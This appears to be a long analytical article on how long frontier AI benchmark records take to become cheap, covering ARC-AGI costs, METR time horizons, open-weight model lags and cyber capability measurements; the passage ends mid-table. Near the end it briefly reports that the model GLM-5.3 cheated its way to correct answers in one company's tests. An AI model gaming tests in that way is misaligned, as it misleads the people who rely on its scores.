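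A constant discount shortens the lag without changing the rate of decline. At Gundlach and colleagues' rates, a buyer who always pays half the list price gets below a given cost ceiling about five months sooner on GPQA Diamond and about three months sooner on AIME. A discount that grows over time also makes the decline faster. If the typical discount had grown from nothing to 50% over two years, the cost on GPQA Diamond would have fallen 7.5-fold a year instead of 5.3-fold, and a tenfold drop would have taken 14 months instead of 17.

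### Have launch costs risen fast enough to lengthen the lag?

Gundlach and colleagues used the same three benchmarks to estimate that launch costs rise 3- to 18-fold a year. Records can become more expensive while tokens get cheaper. In their example, the price of inference falls tenfold but one more point on the benchmark takes 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

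The next table shows how many months each later year's record would add to the lag, at each benchmark's own rate of decline. The last column comes from a separate analysis in the same paper, which compares how fast the record score rose with how fast scores rose at constant cost. The record rose 48% faster on GPQA Diamond, 14% faster on AIME and 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified. On GPQA Diamond, models at constant cost therefore take 1.48 years to gain what the record gains in one year, which adds about six months to the lag.

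| Benchmark | Launch costs rise 3-fold a year | Launch costs rise 18-fold a year | Scores compared at constant cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 8 months | 21 months | 6 months |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 5 months | 14 months | 2 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9 months | 22 months | 1 month |

All the entries are calculated from the paper's estimates. They are all positive, which suggests that the lag until a top score costs a fixed sum was growing between 2024 and 2025. The estimated growth ranges from almost nothing to nearly two years per calendar year, and the upper end is hard to believe. In April 2025, o3 cost 30 cents per GPQA question. If that cost grew 18-fold a year, a record on a multiple-choice test would cost about $23 a question by October 2026, compared with about $1.60 at threefold growth.

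The estimates of launch-cost growth also depend on few models. Gundlach and colleagues had seven record holders on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks, and reasoning models arrived during the period they studied. Switching from a model that answers directly to one that reasons at length sharply raises the cost of the record, but developers could make that switch only once. Fitting a line to five points cannot distinguish such a jump from steady growth.

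The comparison of scores has the same weakness on the frontier side, although it draws on more models for progress at constant cost. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant cuts the yearly gain from 1.30 to 0.68 on the logit scale, so the group states that about half of the progress on that test went with higher spending. Among the seven record holders, holding cost constant changes nothing, and for AIME's five record holders, the fitted equation even has more expensive models scoring lower. The "half" is best read as applying to the best-value models, and the group describes it only as an association.

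Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of fixed budgets comes closer to measuring a lag directly. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, scores rose at about the same pace whatever the budget. On AIME, scores under a $0.10 budget trailed those under a $1.00 budget by three months. At the fitted rate, an 11.7-fold decline per year, a tenfold fall in price would take 11 months. The lag can be shorter because the budget is only a maximum. If the best model under the $1.00 limit cost $0.20, the price had to fall only by half, which takes a little over three months at that rate.

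On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, scores under the lower budgets had levelled off by November 2025 while the record kept rising. This is the paper's best evidence that launch costs were lengthening a lag. But the plateau may have been a pause between releases of cheap models, since an o3-level score became cheap within 15 months of o3's launch, with the release of Luna if not earlier.

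## Expensive records followed over time: ARC-AGI and long software tasks

A more direct way to measure the lag is to find the first cheap model that matched a particular expensive record. ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles on which o3 cost thousands of dollars a task, suits this well because the nonprofit that runs it, the ARC Prize Foundation, publishes costs alongside scores.

An ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In each pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has two attempts at applying the rule to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), every task has its own rule, so nobody can prepare for one in advance. Two people who took a hidden set of the original tasks, now called ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in early 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format,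 and in 2026 ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. Scores on different versions are not comparable.

### Three prices for one record

In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it scored 75.7% with six samples (separate tries by the model) per task and 87.5% with 1,024. The best earlier score on ARC Prize's public list was Jeremy Berman's 53.6%. His system used a language model to evolve candidate solutions. It cost about $29 a task, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). GPT-4o on its own scored 5%.

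OpenAI never sold the preview, so it had no list price. ARC Prize counted the tokens, priced them as if they came from another OpenAI model, and has since changed that model twice:

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per task at 75.7% | Cost per task at 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

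The first two rows are calculated from ARC Prize's token counts. The $60 per million tokens comes from dividing the $6,677 that Willison (2024) noted at the time for 400 public puzzles by the 111 million tokens they took. The $600 is the price of o1-pro. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that this revision raised the estimate from about $3,000 to possibly $30,000 a task. The $3,000 that Gundlach and colleagues cite is therefore the oldest of three estimates. ARC Prize's current table still has one figure at the March price of $600, which is $167 a task for the cheaper run on the public puzzles. At $80 per million tokens, it would be $22.

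The apparent speed of the decline depends heavily on which price is used. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a task, which ARC Prize, quoted by Willison, described as a 390-fold gain in efficiency in one year. The gain would be about 290-fold using the first estimate and about 2,900-fold using the second. The lags to fixed ceilings don't change, because both runs cost more than $10 a task at all three prices.

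*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, gives another reason to doubt the 390-fold gain. It attributes most of the gain to less parallelism (fewer samples per task) rather than better algorithms. The lag is the same either way, but the launch cost of the 87.5% score may well have been higher than necessary. Going from six samples to 1,024 multiplied the cost by about 170 and added 12 points. ARC Prize tested nothing in between, and a few dozen samples might have been enough to gain most of those points. Long reasoning can be just as wasteful. Chollet and colleagues report one puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while its Deep Think mode used 138,000.

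The start date is also debatable. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training tasks, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model with less computing power available for each task. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released version scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. At high effort, it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the model tended to finish the easier tasks first, so the 82% is not directly comparable to the preview's 75.7%.

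### ARC-AGI-1: nine to fourteen months

The cost of matching the 75.7% score fell below $10 a task in September 2025, nine months after the preview. Two systems built on commercial models did so that month, Eric Pang's with 77.1% at $2.56 a task and a new one from Berman with 79.6% at $8.42. Both had a model write many candidate solutions, check them against the example grids and improve the best ones. Measured from when the public could first buy the score, there was no lag at the $10 ceiling, because it already cost less than that.

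The date for the next ceiling, $1 a task, depends on a fraction of a point. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum comment, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.493 a task in November 2025. That is 0.7 points short of the record, or less than one task on a test of 100. Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash was the first to reach the record for under $1, a month later, when it scored 84.7% at $0.17 a task. The lag is therefore twelve months, or eleven if 75% counts as matching the record.

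The cost of matching the 87.5% score took fourteen months to fall below either ceiling. GPT-5.2 Pro beat the score in December 2025, but its cost per task was $1.64 above the higher ceiling. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored 98% at $0.52 a task, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. A $12 ceiling would have shortened the lag to twelve months. The cost of scoring at least 87.5% fell nearly 9,000-fold over the fourteen months, far faster than the average of 13-fold a year that Roodman and Emberson found, but most of the starting cost came from those 1,024 samples.

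The evidence is thinner at ten cents a task. The forum comment lists xAI's Grok 4 Fast at 48.5% for $0.031 in November 2025, which is enough to match two scores from 2024 (43% and 47.5%) but not Berman's 53.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna is the model most likely to have reached the higher scores at this price. *BDH-CQ* (2026) lists it at 34.2% for $0.040 at low effort. OpenAI's 80% price cut on 30 July 2026 would bring that to $0.008, so Luna could use about twelve times as many tokens before the cost reached ten cents. A version of Luna that ARC Prize tested on the day of the cut scored 90.7%. If that version cost ten cents or less per task, the preview's two scores (75.7% and 87.5%) both became available at that price after 19 months. If it cost more, a lower effort setting could still have reached 75.7% for ten cents while 87.5% remained more expensive.

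Purpose-built systems are even cheaper, but their scores belong in a separate series. *BDH-CQ* reports that a small model with 150 million parameters scored 29.5% at $0.0007 a task. That model was tested on the 400 public puzzles, while ARC Prize's scores come from a semi-private set, and its cost is the price of renting a chip for less than a second, with no seller's markup. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses* reports 57.5% at $0.25 and 67.25% at $0.62 from an open-weight model, and warns that other systems followed different protocols. The choice of puzzles alone can change a score by several points. For example, the cheaper run of the o3 preview scored 82.8% on the public set and 75.7% on the semi-private one.

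### ARC-AGI-2: two months or less

Records on ARC-AGI-2 became cheap much sooner. In April 2025, the released o3 scored only 2.9%, at $2.52 a task. By November, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31% at $0.81 a task. The start-up Poetiq then raised the score to 54%, at $31 a task, by running Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement harness, software that makes a model repeatedly check and revise its answers. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a later system that made many calls to GPT-5.2 and reached 72.9% at $38.99 a task.

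In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat them all without a harness, scoring 77.1% at $0.96 a task according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. The table gives the lags in months for the records on both versions:

| Record | First reached | Launch cost per task | Lag under $10 | Lag under $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 75.7% | December 2024 | $27 | 9 | 12 |
| ARC-AGI-1, 87.5% | December 2024 | $4,560 | 14 | 14 |
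| ARC-AGI-1, 90.5% | December 2025 | $11.64 | 2 | 2 |
| ARC-AGI-1, 98% | February 2026 | $0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| ARC-AGI-2, 54% | December 2025 | $31 | 2 | 2 |
| ARC-AGI-2, 72.9% | winter 2025–26 | $39 | at most 2 | at most 2 |

A single release, Gemini 3.1 Pro, set the 98% record and ended both fourteen-month lags and all the lags of about two months, so this table doesn't prove that lags shrank from a year to two months. The three records with the short lags were all set in the few months before that release. If Google had released the same model six months later, and no other model had ended those lags sooner, they would all have been about eight months.

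The lags are also short partly because of how the records were set. Poetiq and the GPT-5.2 system gained extra points by running an existing model many more times, and the next model gained those points with far fewer tokens. A record that needs a very large model may take longer to become cheap, because someone has to work out how to get the same ability from a smaller one.

Launch costs on ARC-AGI-2 include some waste. Only 2,216 of the GPT-5.2 system's 14,106 requests succeeded in its run on the public puzzles. That run cost $19.69 a task, half as much as the official one, and the system's developers suspect that failed requests inflated the official cost. If $20 a task counts as cheap, the lag would therefore be zero or up to two months, depending on which run is used.

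The history is still incomplete for three other scores. A new version of Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 passed it in July with 92.5%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls the model's cost per task negligible, so the lag at the $10 ceiling is probably no more than five months. The 92.5% is harder to match. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists Anthropic's newer model at 90.4%, at a slightly higher cost than previous leaders. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% for $0.20 a task, but on a private set of puzzles that commercial models never see. Chollet and colleagues warn that the semi-private puzzles, which have passed through companies' servers, carry some risk of leaking into training data. Any leak would help later and cheaper models more, and shorten the lag.

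### ARC-AGI-3: records that nobody has matched cheaply

On ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. ARC Prize publishes the total cost of a run, so the costs per game below are that total divided by the 55 games in the semi-private set.

The better of the two early models in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* scored 0.43%. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* then reported 1.5% for over $10,000, or more than $180 a game. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, reached 7.8% for close to $20,000, or about $360 a game. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for $26,098, or $475 a game, and 99.9% for $18,817, or $342 a game.

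A ceiling of $10 a game would allow $550 for the whole set, but the cheapest of Astra's twelve runs cost $17,332. Sol's 7.8% and Astra's scores should therefore all count as unmatched at that price, after about three months for Sol and one month for Astra. These minimum lags are too short to compare with the ARC-AGI-1 lags.

Astra's two scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only its own notes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar effect for Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensing. Lags on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore meaningful only when both scores come from the same harness. If a cheap model scored 65% next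 year with the Provider Adapter, it would appear to match Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness, but Astra had already scored far higher with the Provider Adapter, for less money, on the day of the record.

Even within the Standard harness, the early scores are not quite comparable with the later ones. ARC Prize changed its instructions to models when it tested Opus 4.8, and did not rerun the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000.

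Higher reasoning effort also reduced cost, which is unusual. With the Standard harness, Astra cost $49,791 and scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off. At maximum effort it cost about half as much and scored 62.7%. A model that understands a game presumably wastes fewer moves, and each move requires another paid request. On tests like this one, the cost at maximum effort may not overstate the launch cost.

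The chart on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, according to its notes. That rule would exclude the o3 preview's $456,000 run and all of Astra's, which are the runs from which a lag has to be measured.

### Human pay as the ceiling

ARC Prize also recorded what it paid people, so human pay can serve as the cost ceiling. People received roughly $5 for each ARC-AGI-1 task. The o3 preview's cheaper run cost about five times that, and nine months later Pang's system matched its score at half of human pay. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the two human testers for about a tenth of the money. On ARC-AGI-3, people earned $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, and Astra's 99.9% run cost about 27 times as much. At a 13-fold annual decline in cost, that gap would close in 15 months, though the history of ARC-AGI-2 suggests one new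 model could close it much sooner.

A person solves a grid puzzle in minutes, and the pay for solving one hardly changes from one record to the next. In software, the tasks behind the records have been getting longer. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A longer horizon is a higher record, but paying a person to do a task of that length also costs more.

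Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, argues that the cost of achieving record horizons has been growing too, so the gap between what AI agents can do and what is worth paying them to do is widening. He divides the cost of a task at a model's horizon by the task's length to get an hourly rate, which he compares with a software engineer's $120. If task length and cost both triple each year, the hourly rate stays the same, but if cost grows faster, the best agents become less competitive with people even as their horizons lengthen.

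Ord took his numbers from a METR chart of how each model's horizon grows with spending. Each model has what he calls a sweet spot, the point on its curve where an hour of human work costs least. Past that point, each further gain in task length costs proportionally more, until the curve goes flat. Sweet spots ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Near the flat part the rates were far higher. The last column shows how long each would take to reach a tenth of human pay, or $12 an hour, if costs fell tenfold a year (calculated from Ord's figures):

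| Model and point on its curve | Cost per hour of human work | Share of human pay | Months to one-tenth of human pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% | 0 |
| Grok 4, start of its plateau | $13 | 11% | less than 1 |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% | less than 1 |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | 100% | 12 |
| o3, 90-minute tasks | $350 | 292% | 18 |

GPT-5's two rows show why the end of a curve is so expensive. A two-hour task was less than three times as long as a 45-minute one but cost about 25 times as much ($240 versus roughly $10). A model also fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon.

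Ord calls this moderate evidence. He had few models to work with, and he suspected that the chart overstated costs for OpenAI's models because METR had apparently estimated them from the price of o1. Output tokens cost $60 per million for o1 but only $8 for o3 after its June 2025 price cut. If the chart used o1's price for o3, the corrected cost of o3 would be about $47 an hour instead of $350, well under human pay.

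Denain, writing for Epoch AI, replies that Ord looked only at models that were state of the art when they came out, so his data can't show how quickly the same horizon gets cheaper afterwards. This is a fair objection to calling the burden persistent. Denain estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, the cost of o3's 90-minute horizon would fall to a tenth of human pay within about 18 to 25 months, even starting from the higher price.

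But Ord also expects costs to fall after each record. He thinks buyers will wait for this, and predicts that practical use will trail the METR trend "by increasingly large amounts". How quickly any one horizon becomes cheap doesn't show whether this lag is growing. If costs fall at a steady rate, the lag grows only if each record initially costs a larger share of human pay than the last.

### Horizons under a cost cap

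Redwood Research estimated how METR's time horizons would have grown if spending on each model had been capped at a share of human cost. On tasks at their 50% horizon, it estimated that the models cost about 3% as much as a person would. Under stricter caps, the horizon still doubled roughly every three months, about as fast as without them.

If the capped and uncapped horizons both double every three months, the lag between them is constant. For example, if a cap cuts the horizon to a quarter of its uncapped length, the capped horizon is always two doublings, or six months, behind. Affordable capability would then advance as fast as the frontier, and buyers whose budget is a share of human pay would not face Ord's widening gap.

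Even if the two horizons grow "about as fast," the lag between them could still change considerably. If the uncapped horizon doubled every 3 months and the capped one every 3.5, the lag would grow by two months a year. Estimating a doubling time to within half a month is difficult with only a few models a year.

The 3% figure could be too high or too low. METR kept spending past the plateau, which makes the work look more expensive than it has to be. But if the figure leaves out failed attempts, a success at the 50% horizon costs about 6% of human pay, not counting the cost of checking the result. The 3% figure is also much lower than every rate in Ord's table except Grok 4's sweet spot. Newer models, corrected prices and a different point on each model's curve could all contribute to the difference.

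In an earlier post, Redwood Research explained why the two horizons might grow together. For people, a task that is twice as long costs twice as much. Redwood expects a model's cost to follow the same pattern up to some length, after which each extra hour costs much more. Better models mainly extend the range in which cost rises in proportion to length. The post's charts use invented data, and Redwood says only that it suspects most progress in 2025 was of this kind. It notes exceptions, such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on spending far more on computing relative to human cost.

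The exceptions would lengthen the lag. For work that is easy to check, the post suggests that a model might need eight times as much computing to double its horizon. Human pay for the task only doubles, so the model's cost relative to that pay rises fourfold. If the model's cost falls tenfold a year, each doubling of the horizon would add about seven months to the lag.

A cost ceiling set at a tenth of human pay of $120 an hour allows $12 for a one-hour task and $192 for a sixteen-hour one. A time horizon that doubles every three months grows from one hour to sixteen in a year, so a record run could cost sixteen times as much as the year before and be just as competitive with human workers. But for a buyer with a fixed budget of $12 per task, if costs fell tenfold a year, each year's record would take over 14 months longer than the previous year's to come within budget.

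## Months behind the frontier for open models and for a single graphics card

Several studies measure the lag without using prices. They count the months until a model that anyone can download (an open-weight model), or one small enough for a single home graphics card, does as well as the best model of an earlier date. A model that fits on one card is cheap to run, because the card costs under $2,500 and the owner then pays only for electricity. Open-weight models can be any size, so they are not necessarily cheap to run. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran that open-weight model on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 data-centre chips.

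### One consumer card

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on the best gaming card of the day matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson chose the models by parameter count. They estimated how many parameters would fit on each card by allowing about half a byte for each compressed parameter, 6.6 GiB (binary gigabytes) for results stored while the model handles 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB for overhead. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 22.4 GiB, enough for about 27 billion parameters, and the newer RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB, enough for about 40 billion.

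The lag on each measure is the average time between two straight lines, one fitted to the best scores of models under the limit and the other to the best scores of any model. It was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 12.4 on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The Intelligence Index includes GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so its lag adds little evidence beyond those two.

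The table shows how many months it took to match each record, which an average distance between lines does not show. The figures are calculated from the dates and scores in the study's data. They assume that a single graphics card could run models of up to 28 billion parameters until the RTX 5090 went on sale at the end of January 2025, and up to 40 billion after that.

| Record | GPQA Diamond | Lag | LM Arena | Lag |
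|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 31% | 10 | 1,275 | 12 |
| Claude 2, July 2023 | 35% | 11 | no score | |
| GPT-4 Preview, November 2023 | 42% | 13 | 1,314 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 47% | 9 | 1,322 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 49% | 7 | 1,343 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 54% | 6 | not a record | |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 62% | 5 | not a record | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | not a record | | 1,367 | 9 |
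| o1, December 2024 | 75% | at least 8 | 1,398 | at least 8 |

Most of the apparent drop in GPQA lags, from 13 months to 5, comes from one model. Microsoft's Phi 4 matched four of the records on the same day in December 2024, so the later a record was set, the shorter its lag had to be. Phi 4 also ended the seven-month wait for a model that matched GPT-4o's GPQA score for less than $0.20 per million tokens, so the card lag and the token-price lag for that score end with the same release. o1's score was still unmatched when the study came out, although a 32-billion-parameter model from LG had come within a point of it.

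The lag in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet row is uncertain because it depends on which scores are used. This study uses a GPQA Diamond score of 57.5% for Phi 4, from Artificial Analysis, but Epoch AI's earlier price data gave Phi 4 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56%. With those scores, Phi 4 would not have matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lag would have been about seven months.

Epoch AI calls the lag consistent and gives one average for both generations of card. The two offer very little to compare, because the larger card shortened the wait by more than a few days for only two records in the table. One was o1-mini's 62% on GPQA Diamond. A 33-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 matched it in January 2025 but was too big for the older card, the RTX 4090. The first match that fit the older card was LG's EXAONE-Deep-7.8B in March, so the new card cut the lag from about six months to under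 five. The other record was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's LM Arena score from October 2024, which a 31-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from Alibaba matched after nine months. No model within the older card's limit had matched it when the study came out.

LM Arena scores show clearer signs of catching up. Models that run on a single card gained 125 points a year while the frontier gained 80, so each year they covered about 19 months of frontier progress. At that rate, the lag would shrink by nearly seven months a year. This can't continue for long, because the two trends would cross in about 2026 and a gaming card would then be running the world's best model.

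Longer answers also leave less memory for the model. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the space for stored results to about 15 GiB. By the same formula, the RTX 5090 would then hold only about 25 billion parameters, fewer than the study allowed for the 4090. LG's near-miss model would no longer fit, and the best GPQA score on the card in August 2025 would drop from 74% to 69%. Owners can fit larger models by compressing them more or moving part of them off the card, but they usually lose quality or speed.

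Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, includes no newer study of consumer graphics cards through October 2026. The lag for a single card is therefore well documented only for records set before 2025.

### How a gap in points becomes a gap in months

Epoch AI compares open-weight models of any size with the frontier using its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were three months, or about 7 points, behind the frontier on average from January 2023 to October 2025. For January to late May 2026, it found a gap of four months and 8 points.

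In the 2026 study, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson converted points to months by first finding the best open-weight model available on each day. They then found the most recent day on which the record-holding model was not significantly better than that open model. The number of days in between is that day's gap, and the published figure is the average over all days. The average therefore includes the time that passes before a better open model replaces the current one.

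The word "significantly" greatly affects the measured lag. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, from April 2026, has an ECI of 149.94, just short of GPT-5's 150.00. If catching up requires a score at least as high, GLM-5.1 had not caught up with GPT-5 and was eight months behind. If it had scored a tenth of a point more, the next model to beat would have been Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, and the lag would have been under five months. But GPT-5's score is uncertain by several points in either direction.

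Edwards and Emberson dealt with this by refitting the index many times on resampled benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older record holder in at least 5% of the refits, which is a lenient test. When they required a higher score outright, the average gap grew from four months to six. The six-month figure better matches the lag as defined for the cost ceilings, where a model has to score s or more.

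They compare the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. This suggests an even longer wait, though the frontier moved faster than that in the winter of 2025–26, so 8 points took less time to cover then.

The rise from three months to four is too small to establish a trend. The choice of test makes twice as much difference, and the later average covers five months in which a new model became the best open-weight model only a few times.

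Other measures disagree even on whether the gap between open models and the frontier is growing or shrinking. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index, the gap peaked near ten months in December 2024 and fell to 2–3.5 months by mid-2026. Ihle (2026), who runs the WeirdML coding benchmark, found that across 17 benchmarks the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

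Part of the conflict comes from two DeepSeek releases less than four weeks apart. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, matched Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months old. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, could reason at length and matched scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had first reached 4.3 months earlier. The lag shrinks over time in a trend that starts at V3 but grows in one that starts at R1.

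### Tuning to known tests

The 17 benchmarks are also the best available check on whether developers tune cheap models to known tests, which would make the measured lags too short. Epoch AI hid the name of one game in its cost study for a similar reason.

Ihle measured the time between a closed model crossing a score threshold and an open-weight model crossing the same one, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. This is the lag with the cost ceiling replaced by a requirement that anyone can download the model. Nine benchmarks with public questions and eight with private ones gave about 110 usable gaps. In May 2026, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

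Dating each gap by when the open model arrived avoids making recent lags look short, but it leaves out scores that no open-weight model has matched. The 8 to 10 months therefore mostly describe records from 2025, and the newest records may take more or less time to match.

Tuning may not explain all of the twofold difference. The private benchmarks cover different abilities from the public ones, and all three in the "reasoning" group, where the gap was widest, are private. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosts, some of which serve slightly degraded versions. OpenAI also had access to much of FrontierMath, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have passed through commercial providers' servers. If closed models gained from this exposure, they crossed thresholds too early and the private gap looks longer than it is.

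CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern, though less clearly than CAISI's summary suggests. On GPQA Diamond, a public test, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, so the lag on that test would be close to zero. CAISI also wrote a private software test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, and judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on it than Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

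| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one. On a logit scale, the private gap is still almost five times as wide. But GLM-5.2's gaps with Opus 4.8 on the two tests are about the same size on that scale (both comparisons calculated from CAISI's scores). A comparison with Opus 4.8 alone would therefore show no sign that GLM-5.2 had been tuned to SWE-bench.

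The newsletter Interconnects AI takes roughly the position these numbers support. It presumes that China's leading open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American labs do, because they gain from appearing close behind. It cites WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 as tests where open models lag badly. But the newsletter calls it naive to attribute their whole standing to overfitting.

This suggests that the lag under a cost ceiling could be up to twice as long as measured on well-known public tests. With the full correction, Epoch AI's seven months for one graphics card on GPQA Diamond would become about 14, close to the 12 months on LM Arena, where users bring their own questions. The correction may be smaller when the cheap model is closed, since a company that sells both a large model and a small one has less reason to tune only the small one.

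### Cyber capabilities

Governments have measured the lag most carefully for hacking ability, because safeguards on an open-weight model are easy to remove once it is released. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

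The two ends of the range come from different kinds of test. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these simulations, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the network results less because it has fewer of them.

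GLM-5.2 is the most thoroughly compared open-weight model, and its lag depends heavily on who compared it. Each lag below is the time from the matched model's release to GLM-5.2's release on 16 June 2026. CAISI's assessment is the source for Z.ai's claim about its own model.

| Source | Test | GLM-5.2 is level with | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding benchmarks | between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | at most 2 |
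| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3 |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | 7 |

These rows are for the same model. The "two months behind" figure comes from the developer's claim about its own coding scores, and the "seven months behind" figure comes from a long attack that no developer could rehearse in advance.

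Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It came behind both on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn a vulnerability into a working attack. On CyberGym alone, the lag would be zero. High scores need some care here too, given the tests by the company Irregular reported in Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

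Epoch AI combines cyber benchmarks into a separate index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in October 2026, level with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. This lag is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it is weak evidence that the gap has widened again, because it comes from a different model and different tests. There is still reason to expect some widening. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made two of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has recorded. GLM-5.2 had not reached the level of either, and AISI warned that the narrower gap it had measured could not predict whether open-weight models would follow.

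### From months to a dollar ceiling

A frontier score can become cheap before any open-weight model reaches it, because closed models also get cheaper. Google's small, cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 150.9 on ECI in December 2025, slightly above GPT-5, which had been released four months earlier. No open-weight model in the same data scored above 150 until Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April 2026, another four months later.

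It can also be shorter, because a model that anyone can download may still be expensive to use for a given task. In another Epoch AI study, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Anyone could download its weights, but it would have exceeded a limit of $100 per attack.

AISI published costs as well as scores, so the lags in months under a dollar ceiling are calculated directly from its costs and the models' release dates. AISI used the developers' list prices to work out the cost of the short cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

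| Level matched | Cost per task | Matched by | Cost per task | Lag under $10 | Lag under $1 |
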